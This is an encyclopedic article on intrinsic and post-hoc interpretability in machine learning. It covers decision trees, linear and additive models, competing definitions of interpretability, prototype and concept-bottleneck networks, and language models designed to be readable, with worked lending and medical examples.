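# Intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability of machine learning models, and the use of model size as a measure

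## Decision trees, linear models and black boxes

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its predictions. A model is intrinsically interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to read directly. Post-hoc explanation applies a separate method to explain a complicated model after it has been trained. The *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives short decision trees and linear models with few terms as the standard examples of readable models. Nobody can measure interpretability directly, so researchers usually count something in the model instead, such as the tests in a tree or the non-zero weights in a linear formula. How useful these counts are depends partly on how the models work.

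### From features to predictions

A machine learning model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction. The description consists of features (called "attributes" in older papers), which are recorded properties of the case, such as a patient's age, the length of a petal or the colour of a mushroom. Someone picks a family of functions, and a learning algorithm searches that family for one that fits a training set, which is a collection of cases with known answers. The function it returns is the trained model. The real test of the model is how well it predicts new cases, since it can overfit, which means it reproduces every chance detail of its training set and still predicts badly.

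A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here the x's are the features, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. If the task is to predict a price, the score is the prediction; for a yes/no decision, the prediction depends on whether the score reaches a threshold.

Suppose a lender records three warning signs about each applicant: a missed payment in the past year, debts above half of yearly income, and less than six months in the current job. A linear model gives these signs weights of 2, 1 and 1, and the lender rejects anyone whose weights add up to 2 or more. The lender therefore rejects everyone with a missed payment and everyone with both of the other signs, but accepts an applicant whose only problem is high debts. A reader can work this out from the three weights and the threshold. If the lender changes all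 the weights to 1 and lowers the threshold to 1, the policy becomes stricter and simpler, because any warning sign means rejection.

### The three-sign lending tree

The strict policy can also be written naturally as a decision tree. In the trees described in *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986), every inner node holds a test on a feature, with one branch for each possible outcome, and every end node holds a class. A case starts at the top node, the root, and follows the branch that matches each test's outcome until it reaches an end node, whose class is the prediction.

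The root of the lender's tree tests for a missed payment. If there is one, the branch ends in "reject". If not, the next node tests for high debts. If debts are high, the result is again "reject". Otherwise, the last node tests for a short time in the current job, giving "reject" if the time is short and "accept" if it is longer.

The inner nodes of the tree are its splits, and the end nodes are its leaves. This tree has 3 splits and 4 leaves, three marked "reject" and one "accept", for a total of 7 nodes. Its depth, the number of splits on the longest route from root to leaf, is 3. An applicant with a missed payment reaches a leaf after one split, while an applicant with no warning signs goes through all three.

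The tree is easy to turn into text. Each path from the root to a leaf becomes one if-then rule, as Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz note in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018). The lending tree gives four rules, such as "if there is no missed payment and debts are high, then reject".

The lender could have drawn this tree at a desk. A learning algorithm has to find one in data, and Quinlan's program ID3 shows how. Quinlan's small example has 14 Saturday mornings, 9 of them suitable for some unnamed activity and 5 not, with four features: outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. ID3 chooses the feature for the root by asking how much each one reduces uncertainty about the class. For a group with p suitable and n unsuitable mornings, the uncertainty in bits is

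I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

The uncertainty is 0 when all mornings in the group belong to one class and 1 when the classes are equally common. For 9 suitable mornings and 5 unsuitable ones, it is 0.940 bits. Dividing the mornings by outlook gives three smaller groups and lowers the average uncertainty, weighted by group size, by 0.246 bits, which is the information gain. The gain is 0.151 bits for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so the program puts outlook at the root. All the overcast mornings are suitable, so that branch ends. The program then repeats the procedure on the sunny mornings, where humidity separates the two classes, and on the rainy ones, where wind does, so the tree doesn't use temperature.

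ID3 is greedy: it takes the best split available at each node and does not go back to check whether a worse first split would have led to a better tree. CART, the other well-known tree learner of the 1980s, works in the same way with a different measure of how mixed a group is. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* follows it through a data set of 150 irises from three species. Two tests, one on petal length and one on petal width, sort all but 4% of the flowers correctly. The program could go on splitting until every leaf held a single species, but many of those late splits would fit accidents of the sample. CART therefore grows the large tree first and then cuts branches off, looking for the tree T that minimises

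R(T) + α × (number of leaves)

where R(T) is the cost of the tree's mistakes and α is the price of an extra leaf. A higher α gives a smaller tree. The penalty is there to improve predictions on new cases, though it also happens to leave less to read.

### Ensembles, neural networks and black boxes

An ensemble, which combines the outputs of many trees into one prediction, often predicts better than a single tree. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different random sample of the training cases and can consider only a few randomly chosen features at each split. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and their majority vote is usually more accurate than a typical tree. Boosting fits trees one after another, each to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds their outputs to get the prediction. If the lender used a forest of 500 small trees, a loan officer could read any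 one of them in a few seconds but would learn very little from it about how the 500 trees would vote on the next applicant.

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear model does, and then applies a fixed non-linear function to the result, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the prediction. Without the non-linear functions, the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear model. A small network with 10 features, two layers of 100 units and one output has 11,301 adjustable numbers.

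Any of those numbers is as easy to look up as a weight in the lender's formula, but it is harder to interpret. A weight in the linear model multiplies a named feature such as "missed payment", while a weight deep in the network multiplies the output of another unit, which is a mixture of mixtures of the original features and usually has no name. In *Transforming Rules and Trees into Comprehensible Knowledge Structures*, Gaines judged the internal weights of neural networks to be the least comprehensible, compact sets of rules somewhat better, and hierarchies of familiar concepts probably best, but acknowledged that there was in general no psychologically well-founded measure to support this ranking.

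People usually call a model a "black box" when they cannot see how it works. Large ensembles and neural networks are black boxes because they are too complex to follow. A simple model can also be a black box if it is kept secret, as the three-sign tree would be to every applicant if the lender refused to publish it.

### Why people want to understand a model

One reason is to catch errors. Quinlan describes a medical case in which a tree learner that chose features by information gain picked the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, although specialists judged other features more relevant. Similar complaints on other tasks led Igor Kononenko and colleagues to suspect that information gain favours features with many values. Quinlan confirmed this by showing that dividing one value of a feature into two can never lower its gain, even if the distinction is worthless. A feature with random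 values, different for almost every case, would look like the best possible choice for the root. The specialists could object because they could see which feature the program had chosen, which they could not have learned from an accuracy figure.

People affected by a decision have a different interest in knowing the reasons for it, because they may want to contest it. An applicant who knows that the missed payment caused the rejection can show that the payment arrived on time, or argue that one late bill is a poor reason to refuse a loan. An applicant told only "reject" does not know which reason to dispute. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, mention the "right to explanation" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a legal form of this demand for reasons. Lawyers disagree about how much the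 regulation guarantees.

Finally, people may learn something about the world from a model. The creators of CART applied it to records of 215 heart-attack patients at a San Diego hospital, with 19 variables for each, to find out who was at risk of dying within 30 days. The resulting test had three questions, about the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours, age, and whether they showed sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm. According to the American Mathematical Society, it was more accurate than any other known test. A doctor can memorise it and also learn from it that these three variables matter. The other 16 may also matter, because when two variables rise and fall together, a tree needs only one of them, and which one it uses can depend on small differences in the sample.

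### Comprehensibility as an early goal

People wanted readable models before today's black boxes existed. In the early 1980s, much of the work in artificial intelligence was on expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. Michie, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, defined such a system as a source of both advice and explanation, so rules that nobody could follow would have met only half of this definition. Getting the rules from specialists was slow. Quinlan estimated that interviews usually produced a few rules per person per day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. Learning the rules from examples promised to be faster, provided that people could still read the result as knowledge.

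In 1983, Ryszard Michalski turned that proviso into a principle, the comprehensibility postulate, under which the descriptions a program learns should resemble the ones people use for their own knowledge. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Michalski thought this crucial, but later researchers rarely did more than prefer simple models. Donald Michie went further in 1988 and ranked learning programs as weak, strong or ultra-strong. A weak learner only improves its predictions as it sees more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, and an ultra-strong learner teaches it to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the data. The scale is still in use, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the ultra-strong standard for programs that do research, since a developer's claim that a hypothesis is comprehensible does not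 make it so.

People valued tree learners for producing models they could understand, but the trees were not always understandable. Michie described a tree that ID3 had produced from a complete set of positions in a chess endgame. The tree was correct in every case, but to chess experts it was, in Michie's words, "just a total blackout". Quinlan (1986), in *Simplifying Decision Trees*, doubted that such opaque structures count as knowledge, however well they work. One remedy was to break the task up. In one problem, Alen Shapiro replaced a large, opaque tree with a hierarchy of nine small ones, each of which made sense to an expert. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, still count trees among the most-used interpretable models, provided they are small.

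Meanwhile, the most accurate methods were becoming harder for people to interpret. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, urged statisticians to make more use of algorithmic models, which predict well while treating the process behind the data as unknown. Breiman, who had helped create both CART and the random forest, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but a lower grade for prediction, where forests got an A+. With the later success of deep neural networks, interpretability became a research field of its own.

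Work in the 1980s already suggested that small size might not be enough to make a tree understandable. Kononenko's group changed their tree learner so that every test had exactly two outcomes, which meant grouping several values of a feature on one branch. The new trees were smaller and predicted better, but people found them harder to understand.

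## What it can mean to call a model interpretable

The smaller trees that Kononenko's group produced are not puzzling if "easy to understand" can mean more than one thing. A single test in them could be, for example, "the outlook is sunny or rainy", which matches no category that people normally use. The trees may have become easier to take in as a whole but harder to understand piece by piece.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and argued that it covered several distinct ideas. He grouped these into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and what people can learn from a model after training, even if its workings remain obscure. He divided transparency according to whether a person understands the whole model, its parts or the algorithm that trained it.

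### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The lender's formula easily qualifies, because a person only has to add three weights and compare the total with one threshold. People can disagree about what is "reasonable", but in Lipton's view human capacity is so limited that the disagreement might span only several orders of magnitude. For a decision tree, simulatability can mean that a person can grasp the whole tree or only that they can follow one input through it. A tree with 20 tests on every route has more than a million leaves, so nobody could grasp the whole tree, but anyone could follow a single applicant through the 20 tests.

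A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The lending tree is decomposable because every node is a plain question. A linear model is not decomposable if its features are anonymous codes or elaborate combinations of the raw data. Even a weight on a familiar feature can mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Presumably people at high risk get vaccinated more often, so without those other features vaccination is partly a sign of frailty.

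Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the lender replaces the three warning signs with 5,000 named facts about each applicant and fits a linear model to them. The training is as well understood as before, and the model is still decomposable because each weight belongs to a named fact, but it is no longer simulatable because no loan officer could do the sum by hand for every applicant. Now suppose an engineer condenses the 5,000 facts into three unnamed composite scores. The model is simulatable again because the officer can add up three numbers in seconds, but it is no longer decomposable because the officer does not know what any of the numbers stands for.

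A very small neural network can be simulatable without having either of the other properties. A network with the three warning signs as inputs, two hidden units and one output has 11 adjustable numbers, so a patient person could compute its prediction on paper. But the hidden units may not correspond to anything we can name, and training may produce different numbers depending on the starting values.

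Lipton rejected the popular claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than neural networks, and denied that trees and rules are interpretable by nature. A deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Linear models do better on algorithmic transparency, but they often need heavily engineered features to predict as well as a network that works on nearly raw data. With those features, they lose decomposability. Lipton concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which definition they mean.

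### Comprehensible, justifiable and plausible models

Fürnkranz and colleagues start from the user instead, and define three ways in which one model can be better than another:

- It is more comprehensible, for a given task, if a user makes fewer mistakes when applying it to random new cases from that task.
- It is more justifiable if it violates fewer of the constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes.
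- It is more plausible if a user is more likely to accept it.

Under the definition of comprehensibility, a user makes a mistake by departing from the model, even if the model is wrong. Suppose 90% of a lender's customers repay their loans, and the lender adopts a model that predicts repayment for everybody. The model is wrong about one customer in ten, but a loan officer will never misapply it, so it is as comprehensible as a model can be. Fürnkranz and colleagues use this kind of model, which always predicts the most common class, as their extreme case of a model that is very easy to interpret but in most cases not very plausible and hardly justifiable. Whether it is justifiable seems to depend on the user's constraints. Because the model ignores missed payments, it would satisfy an officer who requires only that a missed payment never improve an applicant's chances, but not one who requires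 that missed payments affect the prediction.

Their rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones conflicts more clearly with prior knowledge about weather, although anyone with a calendar can apply it without error. The forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is just as easy to apply and agrees with experience, but it may not satisfy someone who wanted the weather explained. Only the definition of plausibility captures this shortcoming.

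The same gap appeared in rules that a program had derived from public data about the quality of life in cities. One rule predicted a high quality of life for cities that had hosted the Summer Olympics. Another predicted it for cities that had at least 22 companies or organisations and where musicians had made at least one record. Both rules are easy to apply and both correlations are believable, but users rated the Olympic rule higher. Participants in the researchers' crowdsourcing experiments also showed no general preference for shorter rules.

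Fürnkranz and colleagues hold that a model must be comprehensible to be justifiable, and justifiable to be plausible. Their definition of plausibility doesn't guarantee this, because people can accept a model for bad reasons, such as the presenter's confidence. Lipton had a related worry that developers who optimise post-hoc explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading.

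Measuring comprehensibility by how often people make mistakes when applying a model can miss whether they understand what the model is doing. A chess expert who followed Michie's endgame tree from test to test would probably make few mistakes, yet the experts could not see what the tree was doing.

### Understanding a whole model or a single decision

People may want to understand how a model behaves in general, which is global understanding, or why it made a particular prediction, which is local understanding. In the lender's original formula, with weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2, high debts always add 1 to the score, but whether they change the decision depends on the applicant. An applicant with high debts and a new job scores exactly 2, and could get the loan by paying off some debt. An applicant with high debts and a missed payment scores 3, and would still be refused after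 paying off debt.

A set of rules can serve both purposes. The whole set is a global model, and the one rule that applies to a particular case is a local explanation, as Fürnkranz and colleagues point out. With a neural network, local explanations may be the only ones available. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that would most influence the prediction if they changed. Lipton warned that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map, whereas the weights of a linear model hold for every input. Studying the map for one image therefore teaches a person little about how the network will treat another.

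### Rival uses of "interpretable" and "explainable"

Researchers disagree about what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. Suppose a bank uses a large neural network and fits a small decision tree to imitate its predictions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "interpretable" for models whose own form makes them useful to someone or obeys what experts know about the domain, so the network does not qualify. Rudin calls the small tree an "explanation", but considers that term misleading. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability in 2017 as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and by that definition the tree might make the network interpretable. Tim Miller treated "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms.

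*Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects these and other definitions from 13 publications. Some of the others directly conflict. Burkart and Huber report that "interpretability" usually means understanding how the whole model works. Broniatowski uses "explanation" for a description of the mechanism behind an output, and "interpretation" for relating the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals and values. For Berente and colleagues, explainability is a property of the algorithm, while interpretability depends on the person, so a formula could be interpretable to a loan officer but not to an applicant.

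The newest proposals have not brought agreement. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use interpretability for a model's structure and explainability for its scientific content. In their example, Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because its form would be the same. To explain a model, a physicist has to connect its parts to existing knowledge of the field. If a researcher can see which visual patterns a layer of a neural network detects but cannot relate them to any physical quantity, the layer is interpretable but not explainable. Gambhir and colleagues think the reverse generally does not occur, because people must identify some part or behaviour of a model before they can relate it to theory.

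This resembles the distinction between comprehensibility and justifiability. The rule about odd-numbered days would count as interpretable but not explainable. But Gambhir and colleagues allow both properties to be either intrinsic or post-hoc, so the bank's imitation tree would provide post-hoc interpretability, although Rudin contrasts such trees with interpretability. The physicists leave open whether their definitions are good.

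In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) instead say that interpretability gives insight into the data and explainability gives insight into the model. *GFGE* (2026) has five definitions, including separate ones for the interpretability of data, models and explanations. The last is useful because someone still has to communicate a readable model's result in a way the recipient can follow. Practitioners also disagree. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, and most wanted the field to adopt common definitions.

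Much of this dispute is about what the word "interpretable" means. Most of the disagreement goes away once a writer states whether people understand the model by reading it or through a separate method, and whether they understand the whole model or one prediction.

### Krishnan's objection

Krishnan (2020) argued in *Against Interpretability* that if "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, nobody can judge whether a technical feature of a model, such as its number of weights or nodes, captures it. Defining it as "understandability" doesn't help, because people may want to understand the prediction, the process that produced it or the reasons that would justify it. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, repeats its comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The description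 could be correct and still give no reason to believe the answer.

Krishnan also argued that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, which they can often get in other ways. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, goes through three of these aims. The first is to be justified in relying on a model. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a sufficiently reliable process, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. The second is to prevent discrimination, which people can look for in the model's outcomes and training data. The third is to combine a model's output with human judgement, and for this Krishnan thought it could be enough to know which indicators each side uses. If a doctor and a program reach the same diagnosis from different indicators, their agreement is independent evidence that they are right. If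 they use the same indicators, their agreement mainly supports the doctor's way of processing them.

The general term "interpretable" is vague, but some of the narrower terms are precise enough to use. For example, researchers can test comprehensibility by counting people's mistakes, and mathematicians can prove that a training procedure has a unique solution. Krishnan's complaint about vagueness holds against the bare claim that a model "is interpretable", which Lipton also objected to. Experiments are needed to determine whether the number of nodes or weights tracks any of the narrower properties. Krishnan also acknowledged that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

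The argument about aims is harder to answer. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, say it reaches its conclusion too quickly, partly because interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money. The best reply seems to be that a readable model is useful to people who don't yet know what is wrong with it, just as money is useful to people who don't yet know what they will need to buy. Krishnan's substitutes, by contrast, work best for problems that someone has already thought of.

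Lipton describes a case from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was true in the data because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, these patients would have received less care. Relying on the pattern would improve the model's measured accuracy on the same kind of data, and a fairness check would reveal the pattern only if someone thought to compare patients with and without asthma. A doctor who could read the model might notice the pattern without looking for it.

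Explanations also matter to people who accept all the facts in their case but dispute the reasoning, as the applicant rejected over one late bill might. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) sees no good alternative to explanations in such cases.

Buijsman also questions whether a reliable model is enough to produce good decisions. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people had to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. The experiment does not show whether explanations would have helped. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have improved results little or not at all in such studies, although explanations designed for a specific task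 have helped in a few. When an opaque system does lead to better results, Buijsman accepts that the argument from outcomes gives no reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain. Buijsman asks that people be able to explain the final decision, which they can sometimes do even when an opaque system has helped them reach it.

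## Intrinsic interpretability: models that can be read directly

The three-sign lending tree is intrinsically interpretable because a person can follow its workings to a prediction without a separate explanation method. Many other models are harder to classify, and researchers disagree about whether the classification should depend on the type of model, the particular model, or the person reading it.

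### Constraints chosen for the field of use

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys a set of constraints, specific to its field of use, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They write the training of such a model as an optimisation problem:

minimise: average loss(f) + C × penalty(f), subject to constraint(f)

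Here f is a candidate model, the loss measures its mistakes on the training cases, the penalty is higher for models that are harder to read, and C sets how much accuracy the developer would give up for a lower penalty. The model must meet the constraint regardless of the effect on accuracy. CART's formula for pruning a tree has the same form, with the number of leaves as the penalty.

A lender might limit a model to five features and require that the predicted risk never fall when debts rise. Limiting the number of features would make little sense for photographs, because a model that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Rudin and colleagues think trying to list every such constraint is as futile as trying to list every measure of accuracy.

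Their definition requires a model to be easier to understand, but not necessarily easy. For example, a huge neural network can be sensibly constrained so that its predicted risk never falls as debts rise, but it remains mostly opaque. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* addresses this with a spectrum, which runs from models where people understand how all the variables act together to models with only a light restriction on their form. Rudin and colleagues likewise distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partly interpretable ones.

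In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) turn the definition into a checklist of requirements that experts set in advance. An insurance pricing model must meet all of them to pass. For example, it must show exactly how each factor affects the price, show which factors interact, and leave out unimportant factors. Nobody has to know what every parameter does, so a model that contains neural networks can pass. Two actuaries using the same checklist should reach the same verdict, though they may disagree about what belongs on it.

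The rival view is that some models are interpretable because of their type. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*. They argue that opacity often comes from the type of function, not from the algorithm that learns it, and they define a space of interpretable functions with three families: models that weigh features, models made of rules, and models that compare a new case with earlier ones. But they also require every feature to have a meaning that is clear to the user without further explanation, and they assume that someone can always supply such features. A linear model over meaningless inputs would not count as interpretable under their definition, even though it is the right type of model.

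### How to read the main families

A scoring system is a linear model with few terms and small whole-number weights, called points. Doctors have developed hundreds of them. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one, learned from data, that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep:

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
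| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A patient with a total above 1 screens positive. A 45-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 and screens negative. At 60 she would score 4 and screen positive.

A doctor can also work out the policy for everybody. A man screens positive if he has any of the listed risk factors. A woman screens positive if she has at least two of these three: an age of 60 or over, hypertension, and a body mass index of 40 or more. Anyone who doubts that the requirement should be so much stricter for women can see which number to question. This would be harder with the weights 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8, which Rudin and colleagues use for comparison. Simply rounding such weights is risky because it can remove many small weights that matter together.

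A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction. An algorithm called CORELS learned one from Florida data to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
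4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences but not for a 30-year-old with the same record. A reader can also see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record. The order of the first three rules doesn't matter here because they all give the same prediction. When rules give different predictions, a reader has to check that no earlier rule applies before using a later one.

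Every rule list is also a one-sided decision tree, in which one branch of each split ends immediately, as in the lending tree. A tree that continues on both sides can use different features on different branches. In Quinlan's tree for Saturday mornings, humidity matters only when it is sunny and wind only when it is rainy. A person can understand one prediction by following one path, but has to compare paths to find out when a feature matters.

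In a generalized additive model, a feature's contribution is the same whatever the other features are. The model has one curve per feature and adds up their values:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and each f is the curve for one feature. The link function g converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the contributions add up. For a yes/no outcome, where p is the probability of "yes", a common choice is log(p/(1−p)). If all the curves are straight lines, the right-hand side is the formula of a linear model.

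Suppose a lender predicts the risk of default from two features, with β₀ = −2. The curve for debts is 0 up to 30% of yearly income, then rises steadily to 1.5 at 60%. The curve for time in the current job starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to 0 at 24 months. Two applicants apply after 6 months in their jobs and again a year later:

| Applicant | Debts | Months in job | Debt curve | Job curve | Score | Risk of default |
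|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 47.5% |
| Ana, a year later | 50% | 18 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 33.2% |
| Ben | 20% | 6 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 25.0% |
| Ben, a year later | 20% | 18 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.7 | 15.4% |

The extra year lowers both scores by 0.6, but it lowers Ana's risk by about 14 percentage points and Ben's by about 10. The curves show exact changes in the score, and a reader who takes them for changes in probability will make mistakes.

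If high debts are especially dangerous for people in new jobs, two separate curves cannot represent this effect. The lender can add a function of both features, usually shown as a heat map. Additive models rarely have more than a few of these functions, whereas trees can combine many conditions.

A curve contains more information than a single importance score for a feature. In Guidotti and colleagues' example, built on synthetic Covid-19 data, lung capacity had a positive weight in the additive model overall but a negative one for a particular patient. Developers often force the curves to be smooth, which makes them easier to read but can hide real patterns. Rudin and colleagues mention a mortality model in which the curve for age jumped at about retirement age.

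In the insurance model of Laub and colleagues, a small neural network produces each curve. The network's weights are mostly uninterpretable, but readers don't need to interpret them because the network has only one input, and a plot of its output against that input shows everything it does. Networks that take a pair of factors need a plot of the output against both.

### Three hard cases

The first case is a tree with thousands of leaves, which a loan officer can follow for one applicant but cannot grasp as a whole. Rudin accepts that a logical model can be large while each explanation stays small. But no officer could compare all the leaves to check that the lender treats similar applicants alike. The tree may also be larger than necessary, since a greedy tree learner might use 200 conditions where a tree with 5 would be equally accurate and readable as a whole.

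The second case, the linear model over the lender's three unnamed composite scores, is simulatable but not decomposable. It fails the standard of Guidotti and colleagues, under which interpretability also depends on the reader. One of their examples is a rule about the diffusion capacity of the lungs, which measures how well gas passes into the blood. A lung specialist could use the rule immediately, but most patients could not.

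Finally, suppose the lender puts a new test at the root of the three-sign tree. A neural network scores the credibility of the applicant's letter, and the tree rejects anyone who scores below 0.4. The tree is still easy to read, but a black box now makes many of the decisions. If the network instead only extracted the date of the last late payment, the officer could check that date against the letter. Similarly, Rudin and colleagues point out that people may be able to see that a feature is present in an image even if they don't understand how a network gets from the pixels to that feature.

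These cases count against treating intrinsic interpretability as a property of a model class. It is better to call a model intrinsically interpretable for certain readers and a certain task, because the same model can be readable to a specialist but not to a patient, or good enough for following one decision but useless for checking them all. The class is still a useful hint, since small trees over familiar features will suit most readers. Interpretability is also not a matter of taste, because once someone has specified the readers and the task, they can test whether those readers follow the model correctly.

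### Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks

Prototype networks are neural networks with a readable final stage, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Rudin and others developed, does this for photographs of 200 bird species. Ordinary network layers first turn each patch of the photograph into a list of numbers. The network then measures how similar these lists are to stored lists called prototypes, each taken from a patch of a training photograph. A weighted sum of the similarities gives the score for each species. The network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head resembles one stored patch and its wing bars resemble another. ProtoPNet's accuracy was comparable to that of black-box networks.

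The weighted sum is the calculation the network actually performs, so explaining it requires no approximation. The similarities are harder to interpret. Two patches may get similar numbers because of their colour, shape or texture, and a person comparing them side by side can't tell which. Nauta's group developed a separate method to find out what a prototype responds to, which amounts to a post-hoc explanation of one part of an intrinsically interpretable design.

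Prototypes can also reveal a fault that is hard to fix. Rudin and colleagues consider a network for mammograms that has learned the text on some training images as a prototype. A doctor would notice the mistake immediately, but deleting the prototype could leave one diagnosis with fewer prototypes than the other and bias the network.

A concept bottleneck network has intermediate results with names. One part, φ, estimates how strongly each concept on a list is present in the input x, and another part, ψ, makes the prediction y from those estimates alone:

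x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

Koh's group introduced this design in 2020. It requires training data labelled with the concepts as well as the final answers. The lender could train φ to detect whether a letter mentions illness, job loss or a dispute with the bank, and use a three-term formula for ψ. A loan officer could then check the three estimates against the letter and correct any that were wrong.

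The estimates may carry more information than their names suggest. They are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and if the developer trains both parts together, φ can learn to encode extra information in small differences. It might return 0.90 for job loss in letters from one district and 0.95 in letters from another. The officer would read both values as "job loss", but ψ can use the difference. Mahinpei's group described this problem, called concept leakage, in 2021. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender. Changing its value would have exactly the effect that the formula predicts, but the label would still be incomplete. Koh's group avoided this by training φ separately and giving ψ the true labels during training, so that errors in the final prediction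 could not reshape the concepts.

Other designs let information bypass the concepts on purpose. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it discards everything that is not on its list of concepts. Hybrid networks therefore add a side channel of unlabelled values z, so that y = ψ(c, z). Developers try to make the network rely on the concepts c as much as possible, but the structure does not prevent it from relying mainly on z.

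Gao and colleagues still count hybrids as intrinsically interpretable if the readable components are part of the computation that produces the output, so that changing them changes the output. This excludes tools that only inspect a finished model. The test is weak on its own because changing an unnamed unit in an ordinary neural network also changes the output, so people also need to know what the component stands for.

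### Language models built to be interpretable

A large language model is a neural network, usually with billions of parameters, that produces text by predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gao and colleagues sort the attempts to make such models readable into five design principles:

- **Functional transparency** uses operations with a clear mathematical meaning, such as a separate curve for each input. The model may be less expressive and slower to train.
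- **Concept alignment** ties internal values to concepts that people understand. It may require labels and can limit what the model represents.
- **Representational decomposability** divides the model's internal state into independent parts. In a Backpack model, for example, each word has several fixed "sense vectors", and the model adds them up with weights that depend on the context. Keeping the parts separate is difficult without a lot of supervision.
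- **Explicit modularisation** sends each input to a few specialised modules. The routing makes training more complicated.
- **Latent sparsity** encourages the network to leave most of its pathways inactive. If the pressure is too strong, the model may become less capable or less robust.

These approaches make different things visible. In a modular model, a person can see which module handled a sentence, but the module itself may be an ordinary opaque network. Concept alignment comes closest to naming the model's parts.

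Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, applies concept alignment on a large scale. Its developers, Madsen and colleagues, used a language model to attach about 500 million tags to 44 million passages, then condensed the tags into a library of about 33,700 concepts. A second model labelled the 11 billion passages of the training data with these concepts. Steerling-8B learned from this data by filling in hidden tokens.

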